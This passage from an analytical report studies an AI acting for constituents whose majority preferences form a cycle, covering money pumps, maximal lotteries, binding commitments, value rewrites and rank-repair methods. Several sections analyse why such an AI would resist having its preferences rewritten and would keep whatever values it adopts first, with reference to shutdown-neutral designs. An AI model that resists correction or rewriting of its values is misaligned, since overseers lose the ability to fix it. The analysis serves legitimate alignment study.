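Liu and colleagues prove that, if no vote is tied, the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others, and that the mix then includes at least three answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, find that if one answer does beat all the others, the equilibrium still selects it when the preference model gets the sizes of the majorities wrong, as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. Within a cycle, errors in the sizes change each answer's chance of being selected.

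Munos and colleagues count it as an advantage that, in their example, the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population, whereas a reward model's highest-scoring answer can change suddenly. The equilibrium does change smoothly while a cycle lasts, but it jumps when the cycle breaks. If nine of the 25 people who rank the policies C, A, B switch to A, C, B, the road still beats the clinic by 51 to 49, and the clinic's chance of being chosen is 61%. If two more switch, the clinic beats both other policies and its chance jumps to 100%.

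The lottery also doesn't give each group a chance in proportion to its size, though people may expect it to. The 35 people who rank the school first get a 20% chance of it, while the 25 who rank the road first get 30%. Letting a randomly chosen constituent decide would match the groups' sizes, at 40%, 35% and 25%, but Brandl and Brandt point out that this rule fails their consistency condition for variants of an option. Developers can't be sure of getting a more representative mix by changing the payoffs of the game. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution reflecting the range of people's preferences, even if those preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

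The lottery can also lower total utility considerably. With the utilities assumed earlier, its expected total is 46, against 56.5 for building the road. Halpern and colleagues report a more general bound for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose more reliably when the difference between two answers is larger. Let η measure how strongly their choices depend on that difference. When η is large, the best possible total is at most about η/2 times the maximal lottery's total. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison from each person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For an unregularized reward model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

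Models in actual use don't quite reach this lottery, because developers normally add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the usual algorithms aim for the equilibrium of this modified game. If the original model nearly always said "clinic", the penalty would pull the chances towards the clinic, whatever the constituents wanted. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, describe the resulting bias as unavoidable and give the first proof that a particular algorithm converges without the penalty, provided some equilibrium uses every answer. A new answer almost identical to an existing one can also change the lottery, though an exact copy can't, as Halpern and colleagues note.

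NLHF prepares the model for an opponent that always finds the best reply. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that this goal may be too pessimistic when no such opponent exists. For an AI facing a broker, however, the broker is such an opponent.

### After the draw

In a footnote, Brandl and Brandt argue that the money pump depends on the broker offering the agent only some of the available options. If the agent could choose from all the lotteries over those options, it would pick its favourite and "would not be tempted to exchange it" for anything offered later. This holds until the lottery is drawn, because the AI is indifferent between its lottery and each policy, and so strictly prefers to keep the lottery once the broker adds a fee.

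This protection ends once the lottery is drawn. Suppose the result is the clinic. When the broker then offers to swap it for the road, 60 of the 100 constituents want to accept. If the AI considers each offer separately, it trades the clinic for the road, the road for the school, and the school for the clinic, and loses $300 as it did in the simple pump.

Gustafsson's pump with a draw exploits the AI even if it has foresight, when the draw uses the chances of the maximal lottery. If the AI refuses to pay one fee before the draw, it will pay two afterwards to swap the policy it drew for the one that beats it. Refusing therefore gives it a 50% chance of the road, 20% of the clinic and 30% of the school, with two fees paid. Paying now gives it the original lottery with one fee paid. When the two lotteries give different policies, the margins cancel out on average. In the 31% of cases where they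 give the same policy, all 100 constituents prefer the smaller fee. Paying now therefore wins by an expected margin of 31 points, so the AI pays, although it could have kept its lottery for free by refusing both offers.

So the AI has to stand by its draw, which it could do through a binding rule, like the lock on its plans considered earlier. It would still prefer the road over the clinic, but it couldn't act on that preference. The protection would then come from the rule, since an AI with the same rule could have picked the clinic without a lottery and kept it. The lottery adds fairness between the groups.

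The draw might instead change what the AI wants. An AI that comes to rank the clinic first because the clinic won the draw will refuse the road even without a rule against taking it. But it no longer agrees with the 60 who prefer the road, so it hasn't kept the cycle. If someone lifted every restriction and offered the road for free, the AI with the binding rule would take it, and the AI with changed values would not. An AI could go further and draw a complete new set of values by lot.

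Third, enough constituents may want the AI to respect the draw, just as some wanted it to keep its promise. The AI would then need neither a lock nor new values. Eleven such people are again enough to protect the clinic, but it would take 16 to protect the school and 26 to protect the road, so there may be too few of them if the draw selects the road, which has the largest majority against it.

Even without a broker, the AI has no reason to treat the first draw as final. The clinic ties with the lottery, so the AI is indifferent between keeping the clinic and drawing again. Anyone who can ask for free redraws and decide when to stop can therefore choose the outcome.

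*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies a game that fits the broker better. One model, the Leader, gives an answer, and another, the Follower, sees it before replying. The paper points out that the Leader then gains nothing by randomising. It does best to choose the least exploitable answer, whose worst defeat is smallest. In the example, the worst defeats are by 20 points for the clinic, 30 for the school and 50 for the road, so the Leader would choose the clinic every time. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest against rivals who, unlike the broker, must commit themselves before the draw.

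### Decisions that cannot be undone

A lottery is easiest to accept when the same decision comes up often. An AI that allocates a new budget every month would, over several years, fund the clinic about half the time and each of the others occasionally. A one-time decision doesn't spread the funding this way. If the draw picks the road, 75 people who would rather have the school must live with the result, and having had a 20% chance may be little comfort to them.

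When the AI is allocating something divisible, it can avoid the draw. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing between four parties' proposals for a national budget, three of which form a majority cycle. The best mixture gives weights of one sixth, one sixth and two thirds to those three and nothing to the fourth. Instead of drawing a proposal, the delegates can blend them, which puts 25% of the budget into education, 26.7% into transportation, 30% into health and 18.3% into the military. Without a draw, there is no result that a broker can later offer to replace. But the method assumes that a mixed budget is worth the weighted average of the budgets in it. This may be false if, for example, half the money for a clinic is too little to build a useful one, and Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions leave out such effects.

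Some supporters think the remaining obstacle is public opinion. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes the view that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery" of this kind, though the public would first have to be consulted and perhaps educated. Pásztor and colleagues worry that randomness can be undesirable where people need consistent and reliable answers. These concerns also apply to irreversible decisions, though a deterministic rule doesn't make a decision any easier to reverse. Under the Borda count, for example, the 65 people who prefer the clinic would permanently have the school instead.

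A more serious difficulty is that the lottery ignores how bad an outcome would be. Suppose the road would destroy the water supply of the 40 people who rank it last. Their rankings would not change, so the road would keep its 30% chance. An AI could exclude such options before the draw, but then someone has to decide which ones are too dangerous, and with only three policies, excluding any one of them determines the winner. The clinic wins if the road is excluded, the school wins if the clinic is excluded, and the road wins if the school is excluded.

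## Whether a cyclic agent has reason to rewrite itself

An AI will repair its cycle only if its current values give it a reason to. Those values are the three majority verdicts. In the simple pump, each of the broker's swaps is an improvement according to one of those verdicts, so it isn't obvious that the AI would see anything to repair.

### Grace's argument

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) defended the idea that arguments about exploitation give us grounds to expect goal-directed AI. She later raised a problem for this idea. Yudkowsky's diner pays a penny over three changes of topping and ends up with the slice of mushroom pizza they started with. The diner considered each change an improvement, so Grace asks why they should reform because of the lost penny and ignore the three improvements.

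Grace's second example is a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If it has four apples, it can sell two for $1 each and spend the $2 on one apple, which leaves it with three. If it does this again, it has two. It was indifferent at every step, so it implicitly values four apples and two apples equally. If it trades apples for other things, the inconsistency can spread until it values everything equally. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

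Such a creature can conclude that it would be better to become more coherent or, just as well, less coherent, and Grace sees nothing in its values that favours the first conclusion. She is tentative about this because she isn't sure that the confusion always spreads to everything. She also thinks people do become more coherent over time, and would like to see an account of why.

### The round trip as the constituents see it

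Unlike the diner, the AI is acting for other people when it loses money, and each of them has a consistent ranking. Under the utilities assumed earlier, the three swaps affect these people as follows, excluding fees.

| | Clinic to road | Road to school | School to clinic | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the 35 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the 25 | +0.9 | −1 | +0.1 | 0 |

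The totals would also be zero with other utilities, because everyone ends up with the policy they started with, and the only lasting effect is the loss of the fees. A majority considers each of Grace's three changes an improvement, but no constituent experiences all three as improvements.

The AI clearly prefers the clinic to A-minus (the clinic after a fee) even if, as someone could reply on Grace's behalf, it values only what majorities prefer and not its constituents' utilities. The majority relation compares any two options directly, and it ranks the clinic above A-minus by 100 votes to none. The opposite conclusion requires a chain of verdicts: A-minus beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the clinic. The majority relation doesn't include conclusions reached by chaining. If it did, the AI would prefer every policy to every other, and even to itself. For the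 same reason, the confusion in the apple example doesn't spread to unanimous verdicts.

### A unanimous vote for a binding rule

The AI could act on that answer in the upfront pump, where it pays a fee to keep a clinic it already has because it knows it would otherwise trade the clinic away. If it could adopt a binding rule, before the broker arrives, to refuse all of his offers, it would keep the clinic without paying the fee instead of ending up with A-minus. All 100 voters therefore support the rule. The 40 who rank the clinic first get to keep it for free. The other 60 would prefer a different policy, but they would get the clinic either way, and the rule saves them the fee.

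This derivation is original to this report. It assumes that the AI foresees the offers, that it can bind itself for less than the fee, and that the vote is only between this rule and no rule. If the AI could instead commit itself to accepting the broker's free road, that commitment would beat this rule by 60 to 40. A commitment to accept his free school would beat the road commitment by 75 to 25, but would lose to keeping the clinic by 65 to 35. The cycle therefore returns when there are several rules to choose from. All 100 constituents agree that paying the fee is worse than keeping the clinic for free, but they disagree about what would be best.

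The result also does not hold for every series of offers. In the simple pump, an AI that looks ahead stops at the road after paying one fee. Sixty people prefer that outcome to the clinic, so they would vote against a rule that forbade it.

Still, Grace's symmetry fails in the upfront pump. A change that made the AI pay the broker two fees instead of one would lose by 100 votes to none, while a change that saved the fee would win by the same margin. The AI's own values therefore give it a reason to avoid waste, but not yet a reason to be consistent, because the binding rule removes the waste without changing the cycle.

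### Binding compared with rewriting

A rewrite would replace the majority relation itself. The smallest rewrite would reverse only the narrowest majority, the 60 to 40 vote for the road over the clinic, so that the AI ranks the clinic first, the school second and the road third.

To compare the remedies, suppose the AI will handle 100 separate contracts, each starting as a clinic. In two of them, a broker will attempt the upfront pump with a $300 fee. In 50, someone will offer to swap the clinic for a road at no charge, and no further offers will follow. The other 48 will receive no offers. Each remedy costs $100 to set up, and $300 is too little to change how anyone ranks the policies on a contract.

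The AI could bind itself to a blanket rule of refusing every offer, or to a narrow rule of refusing a series of offers only if it foresees ending up with what it already holds, minus a fee.

| | Fees and set-up | Clinics | Roads | Vote against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $600 | 50 | 50 | |
| Blanket rule | $100 | 100 | 0 | Loses, 40 to 60 |
| Narrow rule | $100 | 50 | 50 | Wins, 100 to 0 |
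| Rewrite | $100 | 100 | 0 | Loses, 40 to 60 |

The rewrite saves $500, but the 60 people who prefer roads would lose all 50 roads. Each of them would give up $300 for a single road, so they vote against the rewrite. The narrow rule also saves $500 and changes nothing else, so an AI that can adopt it has no reason to rewrite itself in this example. The AI would vote against the rewrite even if it were the only remedy available.

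These figures leave out an advantage of the rewrite. The narrow rule works only if the AI recognises the pump, so a broker who reveals his offers one at a time could still lead the AI round the cycle and take $300 in fees. An AI with a consistent order would refuse to complete the cycle even if it didn't recognise the pump. If the narrow rule catches only one of the two pumps, it costs $400, against $100 for the rewrite. The 60 still prefer the narrow rule, because they would accept a loss of $300 for one road and are getting 50 roads. They are sure to prefer it as long as missed pumps don't outnumber ordinary offers of a road. If there are no ordinary offers of a road, both remedies leave the AI with 100 clinics and the rewrite is cheaper, so all 100 constituents prefer the rewrite.

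The number of pumps also depends on whether other agents are present. *Agency and Coherence* points out that an environment without other agents presents traps only at random, while coherent agents look for incoherent ones to exploit. An estimate of two pumps in 100 contracts might be realistic until the first broker succeeds, but far too low afterwards.

The blanket rule does better than the table suggests if free swaps arrive equally often in all three directions (clinic to road, road to school and school to clinic). Each constituent's gains and losses then cancel, as they did in the round trip, provided that utilities add up across contracts. Nobody loses on average when the AI refuses every swap, and the AI avoids the fees from all pumps, including those it wouldn't have recognised. All 100 people would then support the rule, even though it overrules a majority every time someone offers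 a swap. How much the AI gives up by binding itself therefore depends on whether swaps in one direction are offered more often than the others.

A bound AI would still want the broker's road, so it must be unable to undo its commitment, whereas a rewritten AI needs no such protection. But the bound AI keeps the majority relation, so it still responds when people change their minds, which an AI with a fixed order doesn't.

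Commitment also takes computation. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, studied agents that depart from expected utility when they make a series of choices. Such an agent can't always use dynamic programming, which relies on backward induction, because the best overall plan may contain steps that look wrong when the agent reaches them. Jaffray treats keeping to a plan as cooperation between the agent's successive selves, and proposes ways to do it that prevent money pumps and remain computationally tractable. His agents' difficulty comes from how they treat uncertainty, not from majority cycles, but his result suggests that commitment needn't take too much computation.

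### A committee that requires unanimity

The closest developed model of a committee that modifies itself comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) recounts his 2019 argument that a system nobody can exploit needn't maximise a single utility function. It can behave like a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree before the system gives up what it has.

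Such a committee can't go round a cycle. Every member would have to be at least as well off after each swap, and at least one member would have to be better off after some swap. When the committee got back to its starting point, that member would have to prefer the original option to itself.

If the AI replaced majority voting with unanimity, it would refuse to trade the clinic for the road because 40 people would object, and for the school because 65 would. It would also refuse to pay the broker, because everyone would object. It would therefore keep the clinic without looking ahead. This would be a rewrite, since the AI would no longer prefer the road to the clinic. But it would leave every pair of policies unranked, so the AI would stay with whatever policy it happened to have. In the example with 100 contracts, it would refuse all 50 roads, as the blanket rule does, and lose the vote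 for the same reason.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee is stable. In the joint essay, he and David Lorell argue that its members would agree to fill the gaps.

### The contract

Wentworth and Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, and they disagree about the toppings in between.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
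| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David accept a trade only if both prefer the new pizza to the one they have. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract that uses chance. The probabilities below are illustrative.

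1. There is a 20% chance that the pair will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Because of the vetoes, they will keep whatever they have. John's expected utility is 1.2 and David's is 2.6.
2. They consider giving up both vetoes. They would then get anchovy 20% of the time and pepperoni 80% of the time. John's expected utility would rise to 2.6, but David's would fall to 2.2, so David won't sign.
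3. They change the terms. John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing gives David a one-in-four chance of losing his.
4. John's concession turns the 20% chance of mushroom into anchovy. David's turns a quarter of the 80% chance of anchovy, which is also 20%, into pepperoni. They now have an 80% chance of anchovy, as before, and a 20% chance of pepperoni in place of the mushroom. John expects 1.4 and David 2.8, so both sign.

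If David loses his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they rank both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but won't trade either of those two for the other. A utility function can describe the pair in both cases. In the second, it gives pepperoni and anchovy the same value. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with preference gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit or modify itself until it acts like a utility maximiser.

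They call the argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and list several problems with it. The members must have similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. A more awkward problem is that the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade.

### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley, whose rule about options already turned down came up earlier, thinks the contract solves a problem that the short-sighted veto creates. He proposes that the pair compare whole sequences of trades instead. They should reject a sequence if another available one is at least as good for both and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If they have mushroom and know they can trade it for anchovy and then pepperoni, they won't keep it, because both prefer pepperoni. They get the improvement without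 a contract, and the gaps in the pair's preferences remain.

If the pair don't know about the later trade, they may miss the improvement, but they won't know they missed it, so the loss gives them no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could benefit from filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. This concession matters because AI systems have designers, but it doesn't show that a capable agent would fill the gaps itself.

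Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered, and that this is usually the case outside small examples. Thornley responded that the agent should treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow, and never choose a gamble worse than another available one. In the pizza example, keeping whatever they have gives John 1.2 and David 2.6. A plan with the same chances as the contract gives both of them more, so the pair would choose that plan or another that nothing beats. They could follow it without any commitment, because they have no preference as a pair when the time comes to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

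A commenter wanted a stricter standard, under which an agent must avoid any option if another might turn out better and could never turn out worse, counting incomparable results as no worse. Thornley objected that this standard would itself produce a cycle. Suppose an agent has a gap between the clinic and the school. The school would have to beat a coin toss between the school minus a fee and the clinic plus a bonus, and that toss would have to beat the clinic. The clinic would have to beat a toss between the clinic minus a fee and the school plus a bonus, and that toss would have to beat the school. So a standard that is too strict about avoiding waste can create the cyclic preferences that money pumps exploit.

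### Petersen's theorem and its limits

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned the reply into a formal result. His choice rule builds on one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule first eliminates every option that the agent likes less than some other option. If the agent is indifferent between an eliminated option and a remaining one, the rule eliminates the remaining one too. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker. If two plans are still acceptable but one beat the other at an earlier stage, the agent avoids the one that was beaten.

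Petersen proves that an agent following his rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds with or without uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards from the end, it also holds when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, since it uses the past only to break ties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Thornley and Petersen as grounds for doubting that rational agents must maximise expected utility. It adds that many decision theorists don't require preferences to be complete, only extendable to a complete and coherent set.

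Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences, so the rule just fills all the gaps in its preferences at once. Petersen replied that an agent which picks the school over the clinic today might pick the clinic from the same menu tomorrow, which an agent that preferred the school would not do. He also proved that when unforeseen options appear, past choices can settle some of the gaps but never all of them. Both are partly right, because we may be unable to tell the agent from a utility maximiser by watching it carry out one plan, but its behaviour over many separate problems can reveal the difference.

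None of these proofs covers a majority cycle. Petersen assumes Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference, and all three preferences in the AI's cycle are strict. Bradley shows that his rule is guaranteed to leave the agent something to choose exactly when its preferences are Suzumura consistent. Under it, the road eliminates the clinic, the school eliminates the road, and the clinic eliminates the school, so the agent has nothing left to choose. A majority cycle also fails the weaker requirement of being extendible to a complete and coherent set of preferences, because a cycle can be broken only by removing or reversing an existing preference, not by adding new ones.

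A cyclic AI, like an agent with gaps in its preferences, can avoid waste by changing how it chooses without changing what it prefers. But unlike that agent, it has to act against a strict preference to do so.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how strongly they would resist a rewrite. Thornley hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown, but he acknowledges that an agent may have no reason to preserve its gaps. If such an agent comes to prefer the clinic to the school, it will choose the clinic, which is no worse by its present values. The cyclic AI, however, has a reason to keep its preferences. If it reverses its preference for the road over the clinic, it will turn down roads it now wants, and 60 of its constituents will vote against the change.

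The constituents also have less to gain from a contract than John and David do. The pizza contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both members prefer, so they benefit even if nobody is trying to exploit them. In the three-group example, each policy is some group's favourite, so replacing it with another policy or a lottery would make that group worse off. A contract can benefit all 100 people only by saving the money they would otherwise waste.

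## Which consistent values the agent would choose

Suppose brokers become so common that the AI decides to rewrite itself after all. It could become an agent that ranks the clinic, the school or the road first, and any of these would stop the losses. But the AI judges a rewrite as it judges everything else, by which result more of its constituents prefer. A clinic-first successor will build the clinic and a school-first successor will build the school, so the clinic-first successor wins by 65 to 35. For the same reason, the school-first successor beats the road-first one by 75 to 25, and the road-first successor beats the clinic-first one by 60 to 40. The rewrites form the same cycle as the policies, so whichever one the AI considers, a majority would prefer another.

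Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* describes the same structure in votes on which voting rule to use. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but the same reasoning applies to a machine choosing its successor if the machine's constituents care only about what the successor does.

The AI might not always have all three policies to choose from, so its second and third places matter too. Suppose it will face three decisions, one for each pair of policies, and the constituents have the utilities assumed earlier. The ranking clinic, school, road then loses to road, clinic, school by 60 to 40. Road, clinic, school loses to school, clinic, road by 75 to 25, and school, clinic, road loses to clinic, school, road by 65 to 35. Each of the other three rankings loses to one of these, so whichever rewrite the AI chooses, a majority would still exchange it for another.

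### The order of proposals

The AI might go round this cycle forever if it could keep rewriting itself, but a consistent successor will normally keep its values because, as Omohundro argued, different values would lead it to pursue different things. A road-first successor has no reason to become a school-first one, even though 75 of the original constituents would like it to. The first rewrite the AI adopts therefore lasts, so its final values depend largely on which rewrite it considers first.

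Suppose someone offers the AI the three rewrites one at a time, and it has to adopt the last if it declines the other two. The AI works out in advance what it would do later.

| First proposal | What the AI would adopt if it declined | Vote for the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic-first | School-first, which beats road-first | 65 to 35 |
| School-first | Road-first, which beats clinic-first | 75 to 25 |
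| Road-first | Clinic-first, which beats school-first | 60 to 40 |

A far-sighted AI adopts the first rewrite of its values that it hears, whereas an AI that holds a knockout contest before adopting anything adopts the rewrite that sat out the first round. In both cases, the result depends on the order in which the rewrites are considered.

Allowing the AI to decline every rewrite makes it only a little harder to steer. Suppose it has the clinic and will keep it if it adopts no rewrite. Someone who wants the school can't get it by proposing only a school-first successor, because the school loses to the clinic by 65 to 35. But they can propose the school-first successor and announce that a road-first one will follow. The AI foresees that if it declined the school, it would then accept the road over the clinic, by 60 to 40. It is therefore choosing between the school and the road, and it takes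 the school by 75 to 25. The upfront pump uses the same two threats, but there the broker sells the AI a way to avoid them.

The order in which an AI considers repairs to its values matters even if nobody manipulates it. An AI that looks for its own repairs has to start somewhere, and a detail of its search program could determine which repair it reaches first. Requiring unanimity, as Wentworth's committee does, wouldn't produce a choice either. Each policy is some group's last choice, so for each successor there is a group that could hope for something better and would veto it.

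### What majority votes can still rule out

Majority opinion narrows the choice. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, study groups that vote on connected yes-or-no questions, such as whether the clinic is better than the school. A "view" is a full set of answers, and it is consistent if those answers fit together. When the majority's answers don't fit together, the Condorcet set contains the consistent views that come closest to them. A consistent view is among the closest if no other consistent view agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more.

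In the example, three of the six rankings belong to it:

- Clinic, school, road overrules the 60 who prefer the road to the clinic.
- School, road, clinic overrules the 65 who prefer the clinic to the school.
- Road, clinic, school overrules the 75 who prefer the school to the road.

Each of the other three rankings overrules two majorities and can be improved in an obvious way. For example, the ranking that puts the school first, the clinic second and the road third agrees with the majority only in putting the school above the road. Swapping the school and the clinic keeps that agreement and adds another, since 65 people prefer the clinic to the school.

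Nehring and colleagues prove that these closest views are exactly the ones a group can reach by voting on the questions one at a time, following the majority unless earlier answers force the opposite. In this cycle, the majority on the last question is always overruled. If the AI first settles clinic against school and then school against road, it must rank the clinic above the road, even though the 60 disagree. If it starts with school against road and then road against clinic, it must rank the school above the clinic.

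Whenever the majority's answers are inconsistent, the Condorcet set contains at least three views. Which one a group ends up with depends on the sequence of questions, which Nehring and colleagues interpret in two ways. The sequence may be a product of history, in which case the size of the set measures how much the result depends on accident. Or an agenda setter may choose the sequence, in which case the set lists the results that person can bring about.

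Every member of the set is provably the best choice under some weighting of the questions, so an AI that chooses by deciding which questions matter most needs a reason for its weights that didn't come from wanting a particular result. If the three questions count equally and the AI sacrifices the smallest margin, it ranks the clinic first. If it treats clinic against school as less than two thirds as important as each of the other two questions, it ranks the school first. To rank the road first, it has to treat school against road as less than 40% as important as each of the others.

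Even a slight inconsistency can let the order of votes determine which option comes out on top. Suppose majorities agree with a ranking of 1,000 options on every pair, except that they prefer the last option to the first. Only one of the 499,500 majority verdicts departs from the ranking, yet an agenda setter can put any option on top by choosing the order of the votes.

The choice of repair matters much less for an AI that can divide its resources. Suppose each person's ideal budget divides ten units of money, with six for their favourite project, three for their second choice and one for their last. The group votes on how much each project should get. Sixty-five people want at least three units for the clinic, 75 want at least three for the school and 60 want at least three for the road, but no project has a majority for a fourth unit. The closest consistent budgets therefore give three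 units to each project and the remaining unit to any one of them. The order of the votes determines only where that tenth of the money goes, whereas with indivisible policies it determined where all of it went.

### Reversing as few verdicts as possible

An AI might want to keep as many of its present preferences as it can. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav draws each preference as an arrow between two options. Repairing the preferences means removing or adding arrows until they form a single ranking, and the best repair makes the fewest changes. If the majority relation has no ties, each repair reverses some of the arrows.

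Reversing any one of the three arrows is enough to break a cycle of three options. The method therefore returns three equally good answers, the three rankings in the Condorcet set. An AI that asked how to stay as close as possible to its own values would learn only that it shouldn't adopt any of the other three possible rankings.

It is hard to say in general how often this happens, but niplav counted the best repairs for every possible pattern of arrows on small sets of options. The average was 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five, and only about 10% of the patterns on five options had a single best repair. In samples of patterns on six and seven options, the average roughly doubled with each added option. These averages weight every pattern equally and include many patterns with missing arrows, which add to the number of possible repairs. A majority relation without ties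 has no missing arrows, and on three options it can take only eight forms. Six are already consistent and count as having one repair each, while the other two are cycles with three repairs each, so the average is 1.5.

Changing as few verdicts as possible sometimes works very well. In the example with 1,000 options, reversing the one verdict that is out of line restores the ranking, and no other single reversal would. The AI would therefore have a unique answer, even though sequential voting could put any option first. But the answer may be difficult to find. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

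Small corrections made one at a time may not help. niplav quotes an example from Grace of a creature that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally. The cycle remains, because the creature still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now values bananas, oranges and pears equally. The AI would have the same trouble if it compromised by treating the clinic and the road as tied, because it would still prefer the clinic to the school and the school to the road.

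### Using the size of the majorities

The obvious way to break the tie between the three repairs is to reverse the narrowest verdict, as the earlier rewrite does. A voting rule called ranked pairs does this by accepting majority verdicts in order from the largest margin to the smallest and skipping any that would complete a cycle. The AI would accept school over road (75 to 25) and clinic over school (65 to 35), then skip road over clinic (60 to 40), which gives the ranking clinic, school, road.

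Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking here as ranked pairs. It counts how often a ranking agrees with each person's opinion on each pair, and chooses the ranking with the most agreements. With 100 people and three pairs, there are 300 opinions. The ranking clinic, school, road agrees with 180 of them (65 that put clinic over school, 75 that put school over road and 40 that put clinic over road). School, road, clinic agrees with 170, and no other ranking agrees with more than 150. On longer lists of options, the two rules can disagree.

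Nehring and colleagues argue for Kemeny's rule by comparing it with others in the same family. Each rule in the family picks the view that minimises the average of some power of its distance from each person's opinions. Except in very simple problems, Kemeny's is the only one that always follows the majority when the majority is consistent. This gives someone who already believes in majority rule a good reason to choose it, but Nehring and colleagues say they aren't trying to justify that belief.

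The AI can use ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule or Fishburn's version of the maximal lottery only if it also cares how large the majorities are. Most people would probably find this modest addition natural, but the AI would be adding something to its values to repair them.

Constituents can also exploit the rule by lying about their preferences. If 16 of the 35 people who rank the school first claimed to prefer the road to the school, the majority for the school over the road would fall from 75 to 59. That would make it the narrowest of the three majorities, so ranked pairs would skip it and the ranking would become road, clinic, school. All 35 prefer the road to the clinic, so they would benefit from the lie.

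### Separating the circular part

Reversing a verdict changes only one pair of options, while Hodge decomposition spreads the repair over all the pairs. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* to rank items such as films from large, incomplete sets of ratings. It works in three steps.

1. Write down the margin for every pair of options.
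2. Give each option a score, so that the differences between the scores match the margins as closely as possible. "Closely" means that the squared errors have the smallest possible total.
3. Treat the differences between the scores as the orderable part of the preferences, and whatever remains as the circular part. Rank the options by score and discard the rest.

When every pair has a margin, an option's score is the sum of its margins against the other options, divided by the number of options. The clinic scores (30 − 20)/3, or about 3.3. The school scores (50 − 30)/3, or about 6.7, and the road scores (20 − 50)/3, or −10.

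| Pair | Margin | Orderable part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic over school | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| School over road | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Road over clinic | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

The circular part is the same size in all three comparisons. Without it, the AI ranks the school first, the clinic second and the road third, which is the Borda ranking. Jiang and colleagues say their method generalises the Borda count to data with missing comparisons, so the two agree when no comparisons are missing. This ranking is outside the Condorcet set because it puts the school directly above the clinic, although 65 people prefer the clinic.

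The method is attractive because it also measures how reliable its ranking is. If the circular part is small, the ranking accounts for nearly everything in the data. Jiang and colleagues conclude that "one may not assign any reasonable global ranking" if the circular part is large. Here the squares of the circular part add up to about 3,333 and those of the orderable part to 467, so 88% of the total is circular. An AI that used Hodge decomposition would rank the school first, but it would also have good evidence that the ranking means very little.

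When there are many options, cycles can involve a large share of them and still leave some preferences consistent. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't settle on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. An AI in that position could safely rank the two groups and would have to choose arbitrarily only when ordering the foods within each group.

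The method is fast even on long lists, because it needs only a standard least-squares calculation. But its result depends heavily on the margins. In niplav's version, every preference has the same strength, so a cycle of three options gives each option a score of zero. The AI would become indifferent between the clinic, the school and the road. A broker couldn't sell it anything, but it would have resolved the conflict between its three preferences by losing all of them.

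niplav also tested how much of an agent's existing consistency each method preserves. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, and a good repair would leave the fruits and the dairy products in order. Neither method always does this. In samples with seven options, making the fewest changes preserved about 93% of the largest consistent groups of options, on average, and Hodge decomposition about 83%. A proof in the same work shows that no method can guarantee to preserve each of these groups in at least one of its answers unless the number of answers grows explosively with the number of options.

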